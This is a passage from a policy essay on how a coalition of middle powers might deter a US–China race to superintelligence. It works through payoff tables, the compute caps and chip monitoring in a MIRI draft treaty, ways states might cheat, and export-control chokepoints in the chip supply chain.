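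The proposed trade restrictions also seem poorly suited to recruiting ordinary countries. Indonesia buys few chip-making machines, so it would lose little if the Netherlands refused to sell them. If it joined, it would have to restrict the American and Chinese AI services its people already use, and these countries have most of the valuable AI. A general tariff like the one Nordhaus proposes would put much more pressure on a country like Indonesia, though it would also affect far more of the members' own trade.

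Preventing ASI also differs from climate policy in what each country contributes. A member of a climate club mainly cuts its own emissions, and the tariff is an extra. Few middle powers would have built ASI anyway, so they would contribute mainly by enforcing the embargo, and each would be tempted to leave that to the others.

### How a superpower could move from racing to restraint

No matter how many middle powers joined the coalition, the United States or China would eventually have to decide that restraint suited it better than racing. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that this is achievable because the superpowers are in a trust dilemma, in which each would race only for fear that the other will.

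In Katzke and Futerman's numerical example, mutual restraint is worth 10 points to each side and a joint race is worth 1. A state that races alone gets 2, and its rival gets nothing. If *q* is the chance that the rival is holding back, restraint is worth 10*q* and racing is worth 2*q* + (1 − *q*), so restraint is better when *q* is more than one in nine. This is why they say that verification could work even if it were far from perfect. But the required trust rises quickly as the reward for mutual restraint shrinks. If that reward were only 3, *q* would have to be more than one half.

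They also describe a case in which a rational state would race despite the danger. Suppose the United States thinks that building ASI carries a 10% risk of losing control of it, and that holding back carries a 20% risk that China will build ASI, which it considers as bad as losing control. The United States would then build ASI, but a coalition that reduced China's chances to below 10% would reverse that decision. Pressure on one superpower can therefore make it safer for the other to stop, provided that the coalition presses both. If it weakened only the United States, China's chances would rise and the United States would have more reason to race.

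Whether the superpowers face a trust dilemma or a prisoner's dilemma depends on how they weigh victory against catastrophe. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 essay, derives the payoffs from a few assumptions. If nobody builds ASI, both sides score 0. Suppose winning is worth 10 points, losing is worth −10, and a catastrophe is worth −90 to both. If only one superpower races, it builds ASI, and if both race, each has an even chance of building it first.

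Now suppose both governments put the chance that ASI causes a catastrophe at 5%. A superpower that races alone can expect

0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 90 = 5.

The other payoffs follow in the same way. Each cell gives the score of superpower A first.

| Catastrophe 5% likely | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 0, 0 | −14, 5 |
| A races | 5, −14 | −4.5, −4.5 |

Each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer mutual restraint to a joint race. This is a prisoner's dilemma. If both governments instead put the chance of catastrophe at 20%, the payoffs look like this:

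| Catastrophe 20% likely | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 0, 0 | −26, −10 |
| A races | −10, −26 | −18, −18 |

Now neither superpower wants to race alone, so an agreement to hold back would be stable. But a joint race would be stable too, because a superpower whose rival races gets −18 by racing and −26 by holding back. Each will therefore race if it expects the other to, even if it thinks the result will probably be terrible for everyone.

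One game changes into the other at a catastrophe risk of 10 ÷ (10 + 90), or 10%. This threshold would be 50% if a catastrophe were only as bad as winning is good, and 1% if it were 99 times as bad. One reader objected that a leader might expect ASI to save him from ageing and death, which would make winning much more valuable. The essay's author replied that few government decision-makers currently think that way.

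Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, reach the same division from different assumptions. In their model somebody is certain to develop AGI, and two states can choose only between a careful pace and an accelerated one. Let *A* be the value of arriving first, *B* the value of arriving second, and *c* the cost to both of the extra risk from acceleration. Let *x* be the chance that a careful state still beats an accelerating rival. The states face a prisoner's dilemma when

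(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*.

The left-hand side is what a state expects to gain by accelerating while its rival is careful. If the cost *c* is larger than this gain, mutual care becomes stable as well. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) extends another RAND model to include accumulating catastrophic risks, and also finds that they could create conditions for cooperation.

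*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) examines how one side's lead affects the race. It assumes that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. If two rivals are level, the winner takes everything and there is little doubt that ASI is possible, its formulas imply that a mutual pause is stable once a catastrophe is at least 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. Each side would pause whatever the other did only if a catastrophe were at least 8.9 times as bad. Between those figures, each side would pause only if it trusted the other to do the same.

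When one state leads the race, restraint becomes easier for it and harder for its rival. Suppose the leader has a 90% chance of winning if both go at the same speed. If the leader paused, the trailing state would have a chance to overtake, so it would keep racing unless it thought a catastrophe was at least 3.7 times as bad as a safe win is good. The coalition's penalties would therefore matter most for whichever superpower was behind. That is currently China, but the two governments may disagree about that. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, so rivals can easily reach different conclusions about the balance of power.

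The American government currently talks as though winning matters most. Rendall and colleagues quote Donald Trump as saying "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" They think China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, but some Chinese companies do. In 2025, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, announced a plan to reach ASI, with more than $53 billion of investment.

Roussel and colleagues argue that governments are becoming more worried about losing control, which would move them towards the second table. They cite expert warnings, opinion polls, the declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park in 2023 and the safety institutes that followed. This is stronger evidence of worry among the public and scientists than among the people who would make the decision. Most of the official actions they cite date from 2023 and 2024, and Trump revoked one of them, President Biden's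 executive order on AI safety, on his first day back in office. The heads of some leading AI companies have expressed more worry than their governments. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk have both put the risk of catastrophe at 10% or more, which is around the level at which the second table replaces the first.

### How large the penalties would have to be

A coalition can make racing less attractive without changing anyone's opinion of the danger. Suppose it imposes a penalty on any superpower that races, measured in the same points as the tables above. A superpower would then hold back if it was confident enough that its rival was doing the same. How confident it would need to be depends on the size of the penalty and on how likely it thinks a catastrophe is.

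| Penalty for racing | Confidence needed if catastrophe is 5% likely | Confidence needed if catastrophe is 20% likely |
|---|---|---|
| None | Races regardless | 44% |
| 4 points | Races regardless | 22% |
| 6 points | 78% | 11% |
| 10 points | Holds back regardless | Holds back regardless |

A superpower that puts the risk at 5% expects to gain 5 points by racing alone. A penalty has to exceed 5 points to change its decision, and one just above that turns the prisoner's dilemma into a trust dilemma. To make the superpower stop even while its rival races, the penalty has to exceed 9.5 points, the difference between certainly losing and having an even chance of winning.

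Smaller penalties can still help with a superpower that takes the danger seriously. If it puts the risk at 20%, it already wants to stop provided it can trust its rival, and a penalty of 4 points halves the trust it needs. An embargo too weak to sway a government that thinks the risk is low could therefore still sway a worried one. Middle powers might get more from their sanctions if they also spent money convincing the superpowers that ASI is dangerous.

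Trade penalties probably couldn't outweigh the benefits of developing ASI first. Katzke and Futerman write that no realistic commitment between states could change the payoffs when a state's survival is at stake, and the same is probably true of most sanctions. A winner might also stop needing foreign trade, in which case the penalties would no longer hurt it but it would keep the benefits of winning. Amadori and colleagues partly agree. They think even complete economic isolation may not deter a superpower that believes ASI is within reach, so their agreement includes a right of self-defence.

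Penalties have more effect when ASI is further away, because a superpower endures them for longer. Abraham and colleagues show this in a second version of their model, where both states choose again in every round until AGI arrives. Suppose each round lasts a year and racing offers a prize worth 10 points more than restraint. If there is a 10% chance of AGI each year, the superpower can expect nine years of penalties first, so a penalty of just over 1.1 points a year is enough to outweigh the prize. If the chance is 50%, it can expect only one year of penalties, so the yearly penalty has to be more than 10 points. At 80%, it has to be more than 40. Better AI also earns money before AGI arrives, and the penalties would have to cancel out that income too.

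A superpower that believed the AI Futures Project's estimate of 35–65% before 2028 would already be close to the 50% case. The same coalition would have several times as much leverage over a government that expected to wait a decade.

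## What would the agreement limit, and could anyone check?

The coalition agreement could adopt the technical limits in Articles IV to IX of the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. These articles would cap training runs, gather AI chips in known places, track new chips from the factory, check what chips are doing, and restrict research. The draft puts an Executive Council in charge. Its initial members would be the United States and China, and either could veto any decision. A coalition without them could keep the limits but would have to replace the council.

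### The limits on training

The draft would prohibit any training run above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need permission, and smaller ones would not. Further training of existing models would have a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP, because a developer could otherwise keep improving a large old model.

Someone planning a training run of 5 × 10^23 FLOP would first submit the code, the data and an estimate of the total compute. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would check that the code used only methods on an approved list, and both would have to approve the run in writing. The treaty's technical body could then ask for copies of the partly trained model and halt the run if the model showed worrying abilities. It could also exempt uses such as self-driving cars and medical technology.

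Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training, so their draft limits the computing used to train it. They deliberately set the cap low. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft says that about 30 models had exceeded 10^25 FLOP by 2025, so the leading companies would have to stop making models of the size they make now, though they could keep running existing ones.

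That permission is harder to justify now. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought that running existing models would not obviously speed up the creation of ASI much. A year later, by Anthropic's own measure, Claude was leading 26% of the company's AI research and development. By the draft's reasoning, once a model can substantially automate AI research, governments have to control how people use it as well as how they train new models, and use is much harder to check. An agreement signed in 2027 would probably have to be more intrusive than the one MIRI wrote.

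### Finding the chips and watching them

The rules on chips apply to any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, have fast enough links between them, or work together on one job. Scher and colleagues chose 16 partly because few individuals own that many, and partly because of how long such a cluster would take to exceed the cap. They estimate that 16 chips would need about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24, assuming 50% utilisation and a number format in which an H100 runs about twice as fast as in the earlier example.

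Large data centres would stay where they are, and inspectors would be allowed in. Smaller clusters would move into larger buildings, and their owners would use them remotely. Authorities would start with the biggest, which could exceed the cap soonest and are the easiest to find.

| Cluster size (H100-equivalents) | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Target for finding it | Usefulness of satellites |
|---|---|---|---|
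| 100,000 | 3 hours | Day 1 | High |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Day 1 | High |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 | Some |
| 100 | 4 months | Day 100 | None |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 | None |

The targets are ambitious, and the draft sets inconsistent deadlines for finding every covered cluster. Article V gives members 120 days, but an appendix allows two years for the smallest clusters.

New chips would be under observation from the factory until they were installed in a declared facility. A factory that inspectors could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Members could usually buy chips from one another, but buying the machines for making them would require the council's unanimous approval, because a country might otherwise join, build up a chip industry and then leave.

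Inspectors also have to know what the chips are doing. One method is for the operator to declare each job and for inspectors to rerun some of them and compare the results. Another is to connect the chips with slow cables. Chips exchange far more data during training than when they run a finished model, at least with the algorithms of 2025, so a data centre with slow cables could serve a chatbot but would be nearly useless for large training runs. *Fingerprinting* methods are also in development. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes one that would give inspectors raw evidence of how a known cluster is being used, but it does not address undeclared clusters.

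Mechanisms built into chips could eventually enforce some of the rules. Scher and colleagues think it would take two to five years to develop mechanisms that could withstand tampering by a competent state. Until then, they want inspectors on site and any chips that inspectors can't verify switched off.

### What a coalition could run without the superpowers

| Part of the draft | What members could do alone | What would need American or Chinese consent |
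|---|---|---|
| Training caps (Article IV) | License and stop runs at home | Checking runs inside the superpowers' data centres |
| Chip consolidation (V) | Find and gather their own chips | A full inventory of the superpowers' chips |
| Factory monitoring (VI) | Watch chip and memory plants in Taiwan and South Korea, if both took part | Watching American and Chinese plants, and following chips after delivery |
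| Checks on use (VII) | Inspect their own data centres and develop better tools | Physical access to the superpowers' data centres |
| Research limits (VIII and IX) | Ban, license and monitor research at home | Interviews and auditors at American and Chinese companies |

Most of the measures on the left-hand side would cover very little of the world's computing power, because even a coalition of every country except the United States and China could directly inspect only about a tenth of it. Factory monitoring is the main exception, because so much of the chip supply chain is in middle powers. Taiwan would not need to sign the agreement for its factories to be monitored. It already accepts international nuclear inspections without belonging to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and Scher and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for chips.

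The agreement would also affect American companies operating in member countries. Google DeepMind, a leading frontier developer, has its headquarters in London and would have to stop restricted research there if Britain joined. Google could move the work to California, though not every researcher would want to follow. If the United Arab Emirates joined, it could demand to inspect American-run chips on its territory.

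Otherwise, the main value of applying the rules at home would be to build a working inspection system that a superpower could later join. Members would need better voting rules than those in MIRI's draft, which requires the council's unanimous approval for a short-notice inspection of a suspicious site. The United States or China could therefore block an inspection of itself. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, such an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the executive council vote to stop it.

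### What members could see from outside

An H100 uses about 700 watts, so 100,000 of them need 70 megawatts before cooling. Satellites can detect the substations, transmission lines and distinctive heat signature of a site that size. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find data centres down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents. Burying a site's power lines would do little to hide it, because satellites could detect the digging.

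Private researchers can already do some of this. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI's inputs, estimated in November 2026 that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, in Tennessee (*Our latest work*).

A cluster of 1,000 H100s would use about 0.7 megawatts, as many ordinary industrial sites do, so members would depend on sales records, intercepted communications and informants to detect it. MIRI's draft includes asylum for people who report violations and for their families. Middle powers could offer the same to American and Chinese staff without anyone's permission.

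Even after finding a data centre, outsiders would struggle to tell whether it was being used for a forbidden training run or to serve a chatbot to millions of people, because power use, heat and network traffic give only clues. A coalition that penalised states for crossing red lines would often know how large a data centre was but not whether its use crossed one. It could instead penalise any state that refused to admit inspectors to sites above a certain size. That rule would be much easier to enforce, but both superpowers would probably be breaking it on the first day, so members would have to give them time to comply or begin with a confrontation.

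### How MIRI would deal with states that stay out

MIRI worries that a country outside the agreement could build ASI, that members might secretly move research there, and that skilled researchers might emigrate there. Companies outside the agreement could also undercut companies bound by its rules, which would then lobby their own governments to leave.

It proposes both rewards and penalties. States that join could use the coalition's supervised computing clusters, and poorer ones would get technical help and have part of their costs paid. States that stay out would face restrictions on chips and AI services similar to those in the coalition agreement. If an outsider still seemed to be working towards ASI, members could impose sanctions, then launch cyberattacks, and finally seize or destroy its hardware.

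Members would also forbid their own citizens and companies from funding, hosting, teaching or otherwise assisting banned research anywhere in the world. A researcher who moved abroad to do it would risk arrest. The coalition would pay for former AI developers to do safer research, partly to make them more expensive for outsiders to hire.

This is a reasonable way to treat an outsider with few chips. MIRI thinks such a state would need many years of research to offset the coalition's advantage in computing power. But if the outsiders are the United States and China, they hold that advantage, with more computing power already than the coalition could offer as a reward. They also employ many of the researchers whom members would want to keep at home. The ban on assistance would still have some effect, since members could apply it to people, funds and data centres under their own laws. But most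 of MIRI's proposed rewards would help recruit Indonesia or Kenya and do little to recruit a superpower.

### How quickly a fixed cap loosens

A cap on FLOP limits arithmetic, and better algorithms get more out of the same arithmetic. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computing needed to train a model to a given capability falls threefold each year. After *t* years, a run at the cap could therefore achieve what would have taken

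10^24 × 3^*t* FLOP

when the agreement began.

| Years since the agreement began | What a run at the cap is worth in original FLOP | Cap needed to keep capability constant | Time for 16 H100s to match an original run at the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 × 10^24 | 1 × 10^24 | 2 years |
| 1 | 3 × 10^24 | 3.3 × 10^23 | 8 months |
| 2 | 9 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^23 | 81 days |
| 3 | 2.7 × 10^25 | 3.7 × 10^22 | 27 days |
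| 5 | 2.4 × 10^26 | 4.1 × 10^21 | 3 days |

The cap would allow a tenfold improvement in about two years and a hundredfold improvement in a little over four. The technical body could keep lowering the cap, and in an emergency its director could lower it immediately for 30 days. But inspectors would also have to find smaller and smaller clusters, because after two and a half years one H100 could do what 16 did at the start. Governments would then have to monitor individual chips and eventually home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider undesirable and perhaps impossible.

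A better-known figure looks more alarming. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), a study for Epoch AI, found that the cost of achieving a given benchmark score has fallen about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, a newer OpenAI model matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

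But this is the price of running a model, and the various reasons it falls affect a cap differently. Roodman and Bye say the price of a given AI performance has fallen six times as fast as the price of computing power. If they are comparing continuous rates of decline, computing power gets about 1.5 times cheaper each year, since the sixth root of 13 is about 1.5. Cheaper computing does not loosen a FLOP cap, but it does make a hidden cluster more affordable.

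The remaining factor of about 8.5 combines better algorithms, smaller models and competition. Roodman and Bye found that prices fall 75-fold a year when a level of performance is new, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later, possibly because companies can charge a premium until rivals catch up. *How fast is algorithmic progress in AI inference* points out that competition stops reducing prices once they reach the competitive level, whereas technical progress can continue. The 13-fold figure therefore gives little reason to think a training cap would loosen 13-fold a year, and the threefold estimate remains the better guide.

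That rate may still be wrong for a world with an agreement. Researchers made that progress while they had more and more chips for experiments, and MIRI's draft would take away many of the chips and ban much of the research. If progress slowed to 1.5-fold a year, the cap would take almost six years to become ten times looser, and at 1.2-fold it would take nearly 13. How long a cap stayed useful would therefore depend on the research limits. Those limits could also fail suddenly if someone made a large advance. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of about seven, according to an estimate that Scher and colleagues cite. Ordinary progress would have taken nearly two years to achieve the same reduction.

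Models can also improve without more training, for instance by spending longer on each answer. This is getting cheaper, and a training cap doesn't restrict it. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that the best open models that could run on a consumer graphics chip were a year or less behind the frontier. Inspectors could not easily withdraw a dangerous model once people had copies of it at home.

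### Could someone cheat?

Hidden clusters are a serious problem because a small accounting error leaves many chips untracked. According to Epoch AI, Broadcom alone shipped AI chips with the computing power of about two million H100s in the third quarter of 2026. If inspectors lost track of 0.05% of those chips, someone could use the missing ones to exceed the 10^24 FLOP cap in 12 days. MIRI estimates that smugglers may already have brought between 100,000 and one million H100s into China.

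The low cap provides some protection against hidden chips. A thousand hidden H100s could exceed it quickly, but they would need more than three years for a run of 10^26 FLOP. A government could hide more chips to go faster, but it would then have to hide more electricity use, suppliers and staff too. Better algorithms would weaken both this protection and the cap itself.

A cheat could also spread the work over many sites. A hundred clusters of 16 H100s, each just small enough to go unmonitored, would reach 10^24 FLOP in about a week if they worked together perfectly, though slow connections between them would waste a lot of that capacity. The draft treats clusters that cooperate on one job as a single large cluster, and bans research on ways to train across scattered sites. These rules would make the scheme illegal but do little to help anyone detect it, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge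 that dispersed training would be much harder to prevent.

Research that needs few chips is even harder to police. MIRI proposes monitoring researchers instead. The top AI companies employ around 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps hundreds are critical, so governments could interview many of them and check where they work. Inspectors might also spot an unfamiliar method in a licensed training run. These checks could expose a large programme, but MIRI acknowledges in the draft that they might miss a few people exploring a different approach on ordinary computers. The plan is weaker than it was in 2025 because a small team can now delegate much of its research to AI systems, which governments cannot interview.

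The restrictions would also burden honest researchers. The draft would allow work on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis or drug discovery, but officials would have to decide whether a better method for reading scans was also a better method for training general AI. In a democracy, scientists would probably challenge some of those decisions in court.

### What happens when the limits end?

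Critics of a pause often warn of an "overhang". If chips and ideas accumulate while a cap limits their use, a developer could use them all at once when the cap ends. Several years' worth of progress might then happen in weeks, with less chance to learn from the models in between.

The size of the jump depends on what the agreement restricts. Epoch AI finds that AI computing capacity recently grew 2.6-fold in a year. Five years at that rate would multiply capacity by about 120, and algorithmic progress of threefold a year would multiply the effect by another 243. If a treaty limited only training runs, developers could by then be able to do the equivalent of a run 29,000 times as large. If it also held growth in chips to 5% a year and algorithmic progress to 1.2-fold a year, the combined increase would be about threefold.

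MIRI's draft includes ways to limit an overhang. The council could restrict annual AI chip production to replacements and a modest expansion, and the research restrictions cover chip design as well as algorithms. Governments could also raise the cap in small steps. Even so, an overhang would exist from the first day, because the draft leaves existing chips in place and a cluster of 100,000 H100s could complete a 10^26 FLOP run in 12 days. Scher and colleagues considered dismantling the chips and their supply chain, after which a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. They decided that the benefits of using today's AI were worth the shorter warning time.

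Raising the cap in steps would work only if the members agreed to end the limits. A state that wanted to leave would have to give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable its large clusters and chip-making machines. It's hard to imagine a superpower doing so. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite the sanctions that followed. Scher and colleagues mention several stronger safeguards, including switches that would let the United States and China permanently shut down each other's clusters. They also suggest putting important data centres in third countries, which could confiscate them if the owner withdrew. Middle powers would be obvious hosts, but a superpower would first have to agree to build there.

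## Could export controls on chip-making starve a superpower's AI programme?

Middle powers don't need a superpower's permission to stop selling it chips and chip-making machines. How soon that would hurt depends on what they withhold. Without deliveries of finished chips, data-centre builders would run out within weeks. Without spare parts and servicing, chip factories would deteriorate over months. If middle powers withheld only new machines, existing factories would carry on as before but could not expand.

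### The chokepoints

The Dutch company ASML has a monopoly on extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines. Inside each one, a laser from the German firm Trumpf hits droplets of molten tin, which give off the light, and mirrors from Zeiss direct it onto the wafer. ASML also leads the market for the older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, but Japan's Nikon and Canon also make them.

A ban on new machines would probably take a year or more to reduce the supply of chips, because a factory needs months to install a machine and months more to turn wafers into finished processors. A ban on servicing could do more damage, since it would affect machines already in use. IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) reports that Chinese factories have more than 300 ASML systems, and that without ASML's maintenance the factories' yields (the share of chips that work) would fall within 12–18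 months. EUV machines are more delicate and might deteriorate sooner.

ASML would also be the hardest company in the chain to replace. It and its suppliers took about two decades to turn EUV from a laboratory demonstration into a tool for mass production, which began in 2019. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese engineers had built a prototype EUV machine that had not yet made working chips. The government's target for doing so was 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

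Germany could halt ASML's production by withholding the optics. The American government has already tried to use this dependence against China. It pressed European countries to control exports of components from Zeiss, Trumpf and the chemical company BASF because it feared China would build a rival to ASML, according to CERRE's *Transatlantic cooperation on AI and national security* (2026).

A Dutch embargo on American chip factories would do little to American AI, because most of its chips are made in Taiwan. WireScreen's *GPU & AI Compute Intelligence* estimates that Taiwan made about 90% of leading-edge AI chips in 2025, South Korea 6%, the United States 3% and China 1%. To reduce the American supply, the Netherlands would have to stop servicing TSMC's machines in Taiwan. Those machines also print processors for phones and laptops, so a servicing ban could not target AI chips alone.

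TSMC itself could be much more selective, because it knows which chips it is making and for whom. *TSMC Hits 75% of Pure-Play Foundry Revenue in Q3* (Voltgrid News, 2026) reports its share for the third quarter of 2026 among foundries that only make chips to other firms' designs. Nearly all advanced AI chips are also packaged in Taiwan, according to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), so until recently even a processor made in Arizona usually had to be sent there before anyone could use it.

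Each AI processor also needs high-bandwidth memory. SK Hynix and Samsung supplied roughly four fifths of it in 2025, and the American company Micron supplied most of the rest, largely from plants in Taiwan and Japan. 凤凰网's *刷新历史纪录！全球芯片Q3销售额破3.47万亿元* (2026) reports that SK Hynix and Micron have sold all their high-bandwidth memory for 2026, and that some customers are reserving supplies for 2027 and 2028. If South Korea stopped exporting this memory, TSMC could keep making processors but could not complete most of them.

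Japanese firms make about 90% of high-end photoresist, the light-sensitive coating that records the pattern on a wafer. Tokyo Electron makes nearly all the machines that apply this coating for EUV. Photoresist expires within months, so factories can't stockpile years' worth. A chemical company elsewhere could learn to make it sooner than anyone could copy ASML's machines, but a chip-maker has to test each new formula carefully, because a slight impurity can ruin whole batches of chips.

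The replacement times below are rough guesses for a superpower that spends freely. They would all be longer if members also withheld the tools needed to build a replacement.

| What members would withhold | Their share of the market | When supply would fall | Time to replace |
|---|---|---|---|
| New EUV machines | 100% | After 1–2 years | 5–10 years or more |
| ASML's parts and servicing | Nearly 100% for its own machines | Within 12–18 months | Several years |
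| TSMC's finished AI chips | About 90% | Within weeks | 3–5 years |
| South Korean high-bandwidth memory | About 80% | Within a few months | 2–4 years |
| Japanese high-end photoresist | About 90% | Within a few months | 1–3 years |

### What the United States could still train

Even a complete cut-off would leave the United States with the chips it already has. Nobody publishes an exact count of existing chips, but estimates allow a rough one. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, roughly 3% of the world's stock, which implies a world total of about 22 million. Nvidia shipped 2.96 million in the last quarter of that year, or 65.5% of the shipments in Voronoi's *Ranked*, so the leading makers together shipped about 4.5 million.

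Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart report in the November issue of *The Epoch Brief* that quarterly additions to the world's AI computing capacity have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If that continued through 2026, the world has added almost 30 million H100-equivalents this year and now has about 50 million. The true number may be higher, since figures in Liang's *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (2026) imply that there were already 44 million in July.

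According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States. That would be about 36 million H100-equivalents.

Chips also fail. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, it recorded 148 interruptions from faulty chips and 72 from faulty chip memory in 54 days. If each of those faults had destroyed a chip, Meta would have lost about 9% a year. Many faults are repairable, so a 10% annual loss is a cautious assumption. The stock after *t* years without new supply would be

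36 million × 0.9^*t*.

Suppose the government or a company uses a tenth of these chips for one training run lasting 100 days, and each H100-equivalent achieves 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second, the same 40% utilisation as in the first training example. On the day of the cut-off, the run could be as large as

3.6 million × 4 × 10^14 × 8.64 million seconds ≈ 1.2 × 10^28 FLOP.

That is 25 times the largest training run for which Epoch AI has an estimate, about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The next table gives later runs as multiples of that run. It counts better algorithms as extra FLOP, assuming they improve either threefold a year, as in the discussion of training caps, or 1.5-fold. The second column assumes that the United States would otherwise keep getting 78% of the world's new computing power, its share in the first half of 2026, and that growth would continue at 2.5-fold a year.

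| Years after the cut-off | American stock if sales continued | American stock after a cut-off | Largest run, same algorithms | Algorithms 1.5 times better each year | Algorithms 3 times better each year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36 million | 36 million | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| 1 | 97 million | 32 million | 22 | 34 | 67 |
| 2 | 250 million | 29 million | 20 | 45 | 180 |
| 3 | 630 million | 26 million | 18 | 61 | 490 |

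After three years the United States would have about 4% of the chips it might otherwise have had, and could still train a model far larger than any whose size is publicly known. The result does not depend much on the failure rate, because even if 20% of the chips failed each year, half would still work after three years.

The chips' location matters more, because a run on 3.6 million H100-equivalents would have to connect several sites. The largest data centre had about 300,000 in mid-2025, and Epoch AI finds that the size of the largest has doubled every seven months, so it may now have around 1.5 million. A run at one site of that size would be about ten times as large as the biggest known run, compared with 25 times for a run on all 3.6 million.

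The frontier companies could also take over chips that others are using. At the end of 2025, the five largest American developers used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents, according to median estimates in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). The whole country had about 16 million, so they could have grown about 2.6-fold without any new chips. OpenAI's computing power has been growing fourfold a year. If all five developers grew at that rate, they would be using all of the country's existing chips in around eight months.

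The companies would also have to divide their computing between training and serving customers. About half of OpenAI's computing in 2025 went on running its products. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla, 2026) found that demand for AI output was growing much faster than the capacity to produce it, so if supply were frozen, prices would rise and each large training run would cost more in lost sales. A government that took over the programme could order the companies to put training first.

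Once the reserve was gone, progress would slow. The computing used for frontier training runs has recently grown about fivefold a year and algorithms have improved threefold, so effective computing has grown about 15-fold a year. After a cut-off it would grow only 2.7-fold a year, because algorithms would keep improving but chips would fail. An ordinary year's progress would then take 2.7 years, or nine years if algorithms improved only 1.5-fold a year.

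Automated AI research could undo much of this. If it doubled the pace of algorithmic progress, the annual improvement would rise from threefold to ninefold, and after two years the largest training run would be equivalent to one about 1,600 times the size of today's record. The 36 million chips would be more than enough to run large numbers of automated researchers. But they would also need chips for experiments, and a fixed stock might hold them back.

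To prevent ASI, a cut-off therefore has to come with limits on the chips already installed. If all the American chips could work together perfectly, they would take about 70 seconds to exceed the 10^24 FLOP cap that Scher and colleagues propose. Export controls could deny a superpower the hundreds of millions of additional chips it expects to buy, but that would matter a great deal only if building ASI requires them.

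### How the United States could hit back

ASML makes the light sources for its EUV machines in San Diego and other modules in Connecticut. The American government could block exports of those parts, and ASML could not finish new machines without them.

The United States could also use the foreign direct product rule, which extends its export law to goods that foreign companies make abroad with certain American technology, software or equipment. Almost every advanced chip factory uses American tools, so the United States can require a licence for a chip that a Taiwanese company makes in Taiwan and sells to a Chinese customer. In 2020 it used the rule to stop TSMC from making chips for Huawei. Brookings notes that the rule also covers some chip-making equipment made abroad.

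The newest dispute is over the MATCH Act, a bill introduced in Congress in April 2026 that would extend the export controls further. It would give allies such as the Netherlands and Japan 150 days to match American restrictions on DUV machines for China. If they did not, the United States would enforce the restrictions itself through the foreign direct product rule. The bill covers servicing as well as new sales, and ASML's finance chief said a full servicing ban could reduce the company's revenue by 14–15%.

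The Dutch government has called the bill's reach unacceptable between partners (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML* (Ma, 2026), an article in a Chinese state newspaper that draws on Reuters and Bloomberg, reports that the Dutch trade minister is working with the European Commission, Germany and France to stop the bill, and that they may consider countermeasures if it passes. European governments can evidently organise against American export policy, but so far they have done so to keep selling, which is much easier to unite around than an embargo.

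The foreign direct product rule lets the United States block sales, but not compel them. If the Netherlands refused to supply American factories and the United States then refused to supply ASML, neither side could make an EUV machine. That would be a disaster for both in an ordinary trade dispute, but it would bring a coalition that wanted fewer AI chips in the world closer to its goal, so the threat would deter it less. The United States would do better to withhold things the coalition's members need for other reasons, especially military protection.

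Taiwan could reduce American chip supplies faster than any other state, but it also has the most to lose by doing so. It buys most of its weapons from the United States and hopes for American help if China invades. North American customers provide about three quarters of TSMC's revenue. Embargoing them would cut off Taiwan's main source of income from chips and remove one of the strongest reasons for the United States to defend the island.

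South Korea faces a nuclear-armed neighbour and hosts about 28,500 American troops. Japan also relies on American forces. The Netherlands and Germany depend on the United States through NATO, but neither has a neighbour that claims its territory. A coalition might therefore find it easier to recruit the states whose controls work slowly than those whose controls work at once.

American factories would eventually reduce this leverage. TSMC's first plant in Arizona is running, and the company is building more. *High Stakes in the U.S.-China AI Chip Race* describes continuing problems with worker training, permits and suppliers, and says Arizona is still far from being able to replace Taiwan. The United States could seize the plants in an emergency, but it would still need Taiwanese engineers, Japanese chemicals and ASML's servicing to run them. An embargo would make Congress willing to pay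 almost anything for substitutes, so the coalition would probably get only one good chance to use an embargo.

### Would a cut-off favour China?

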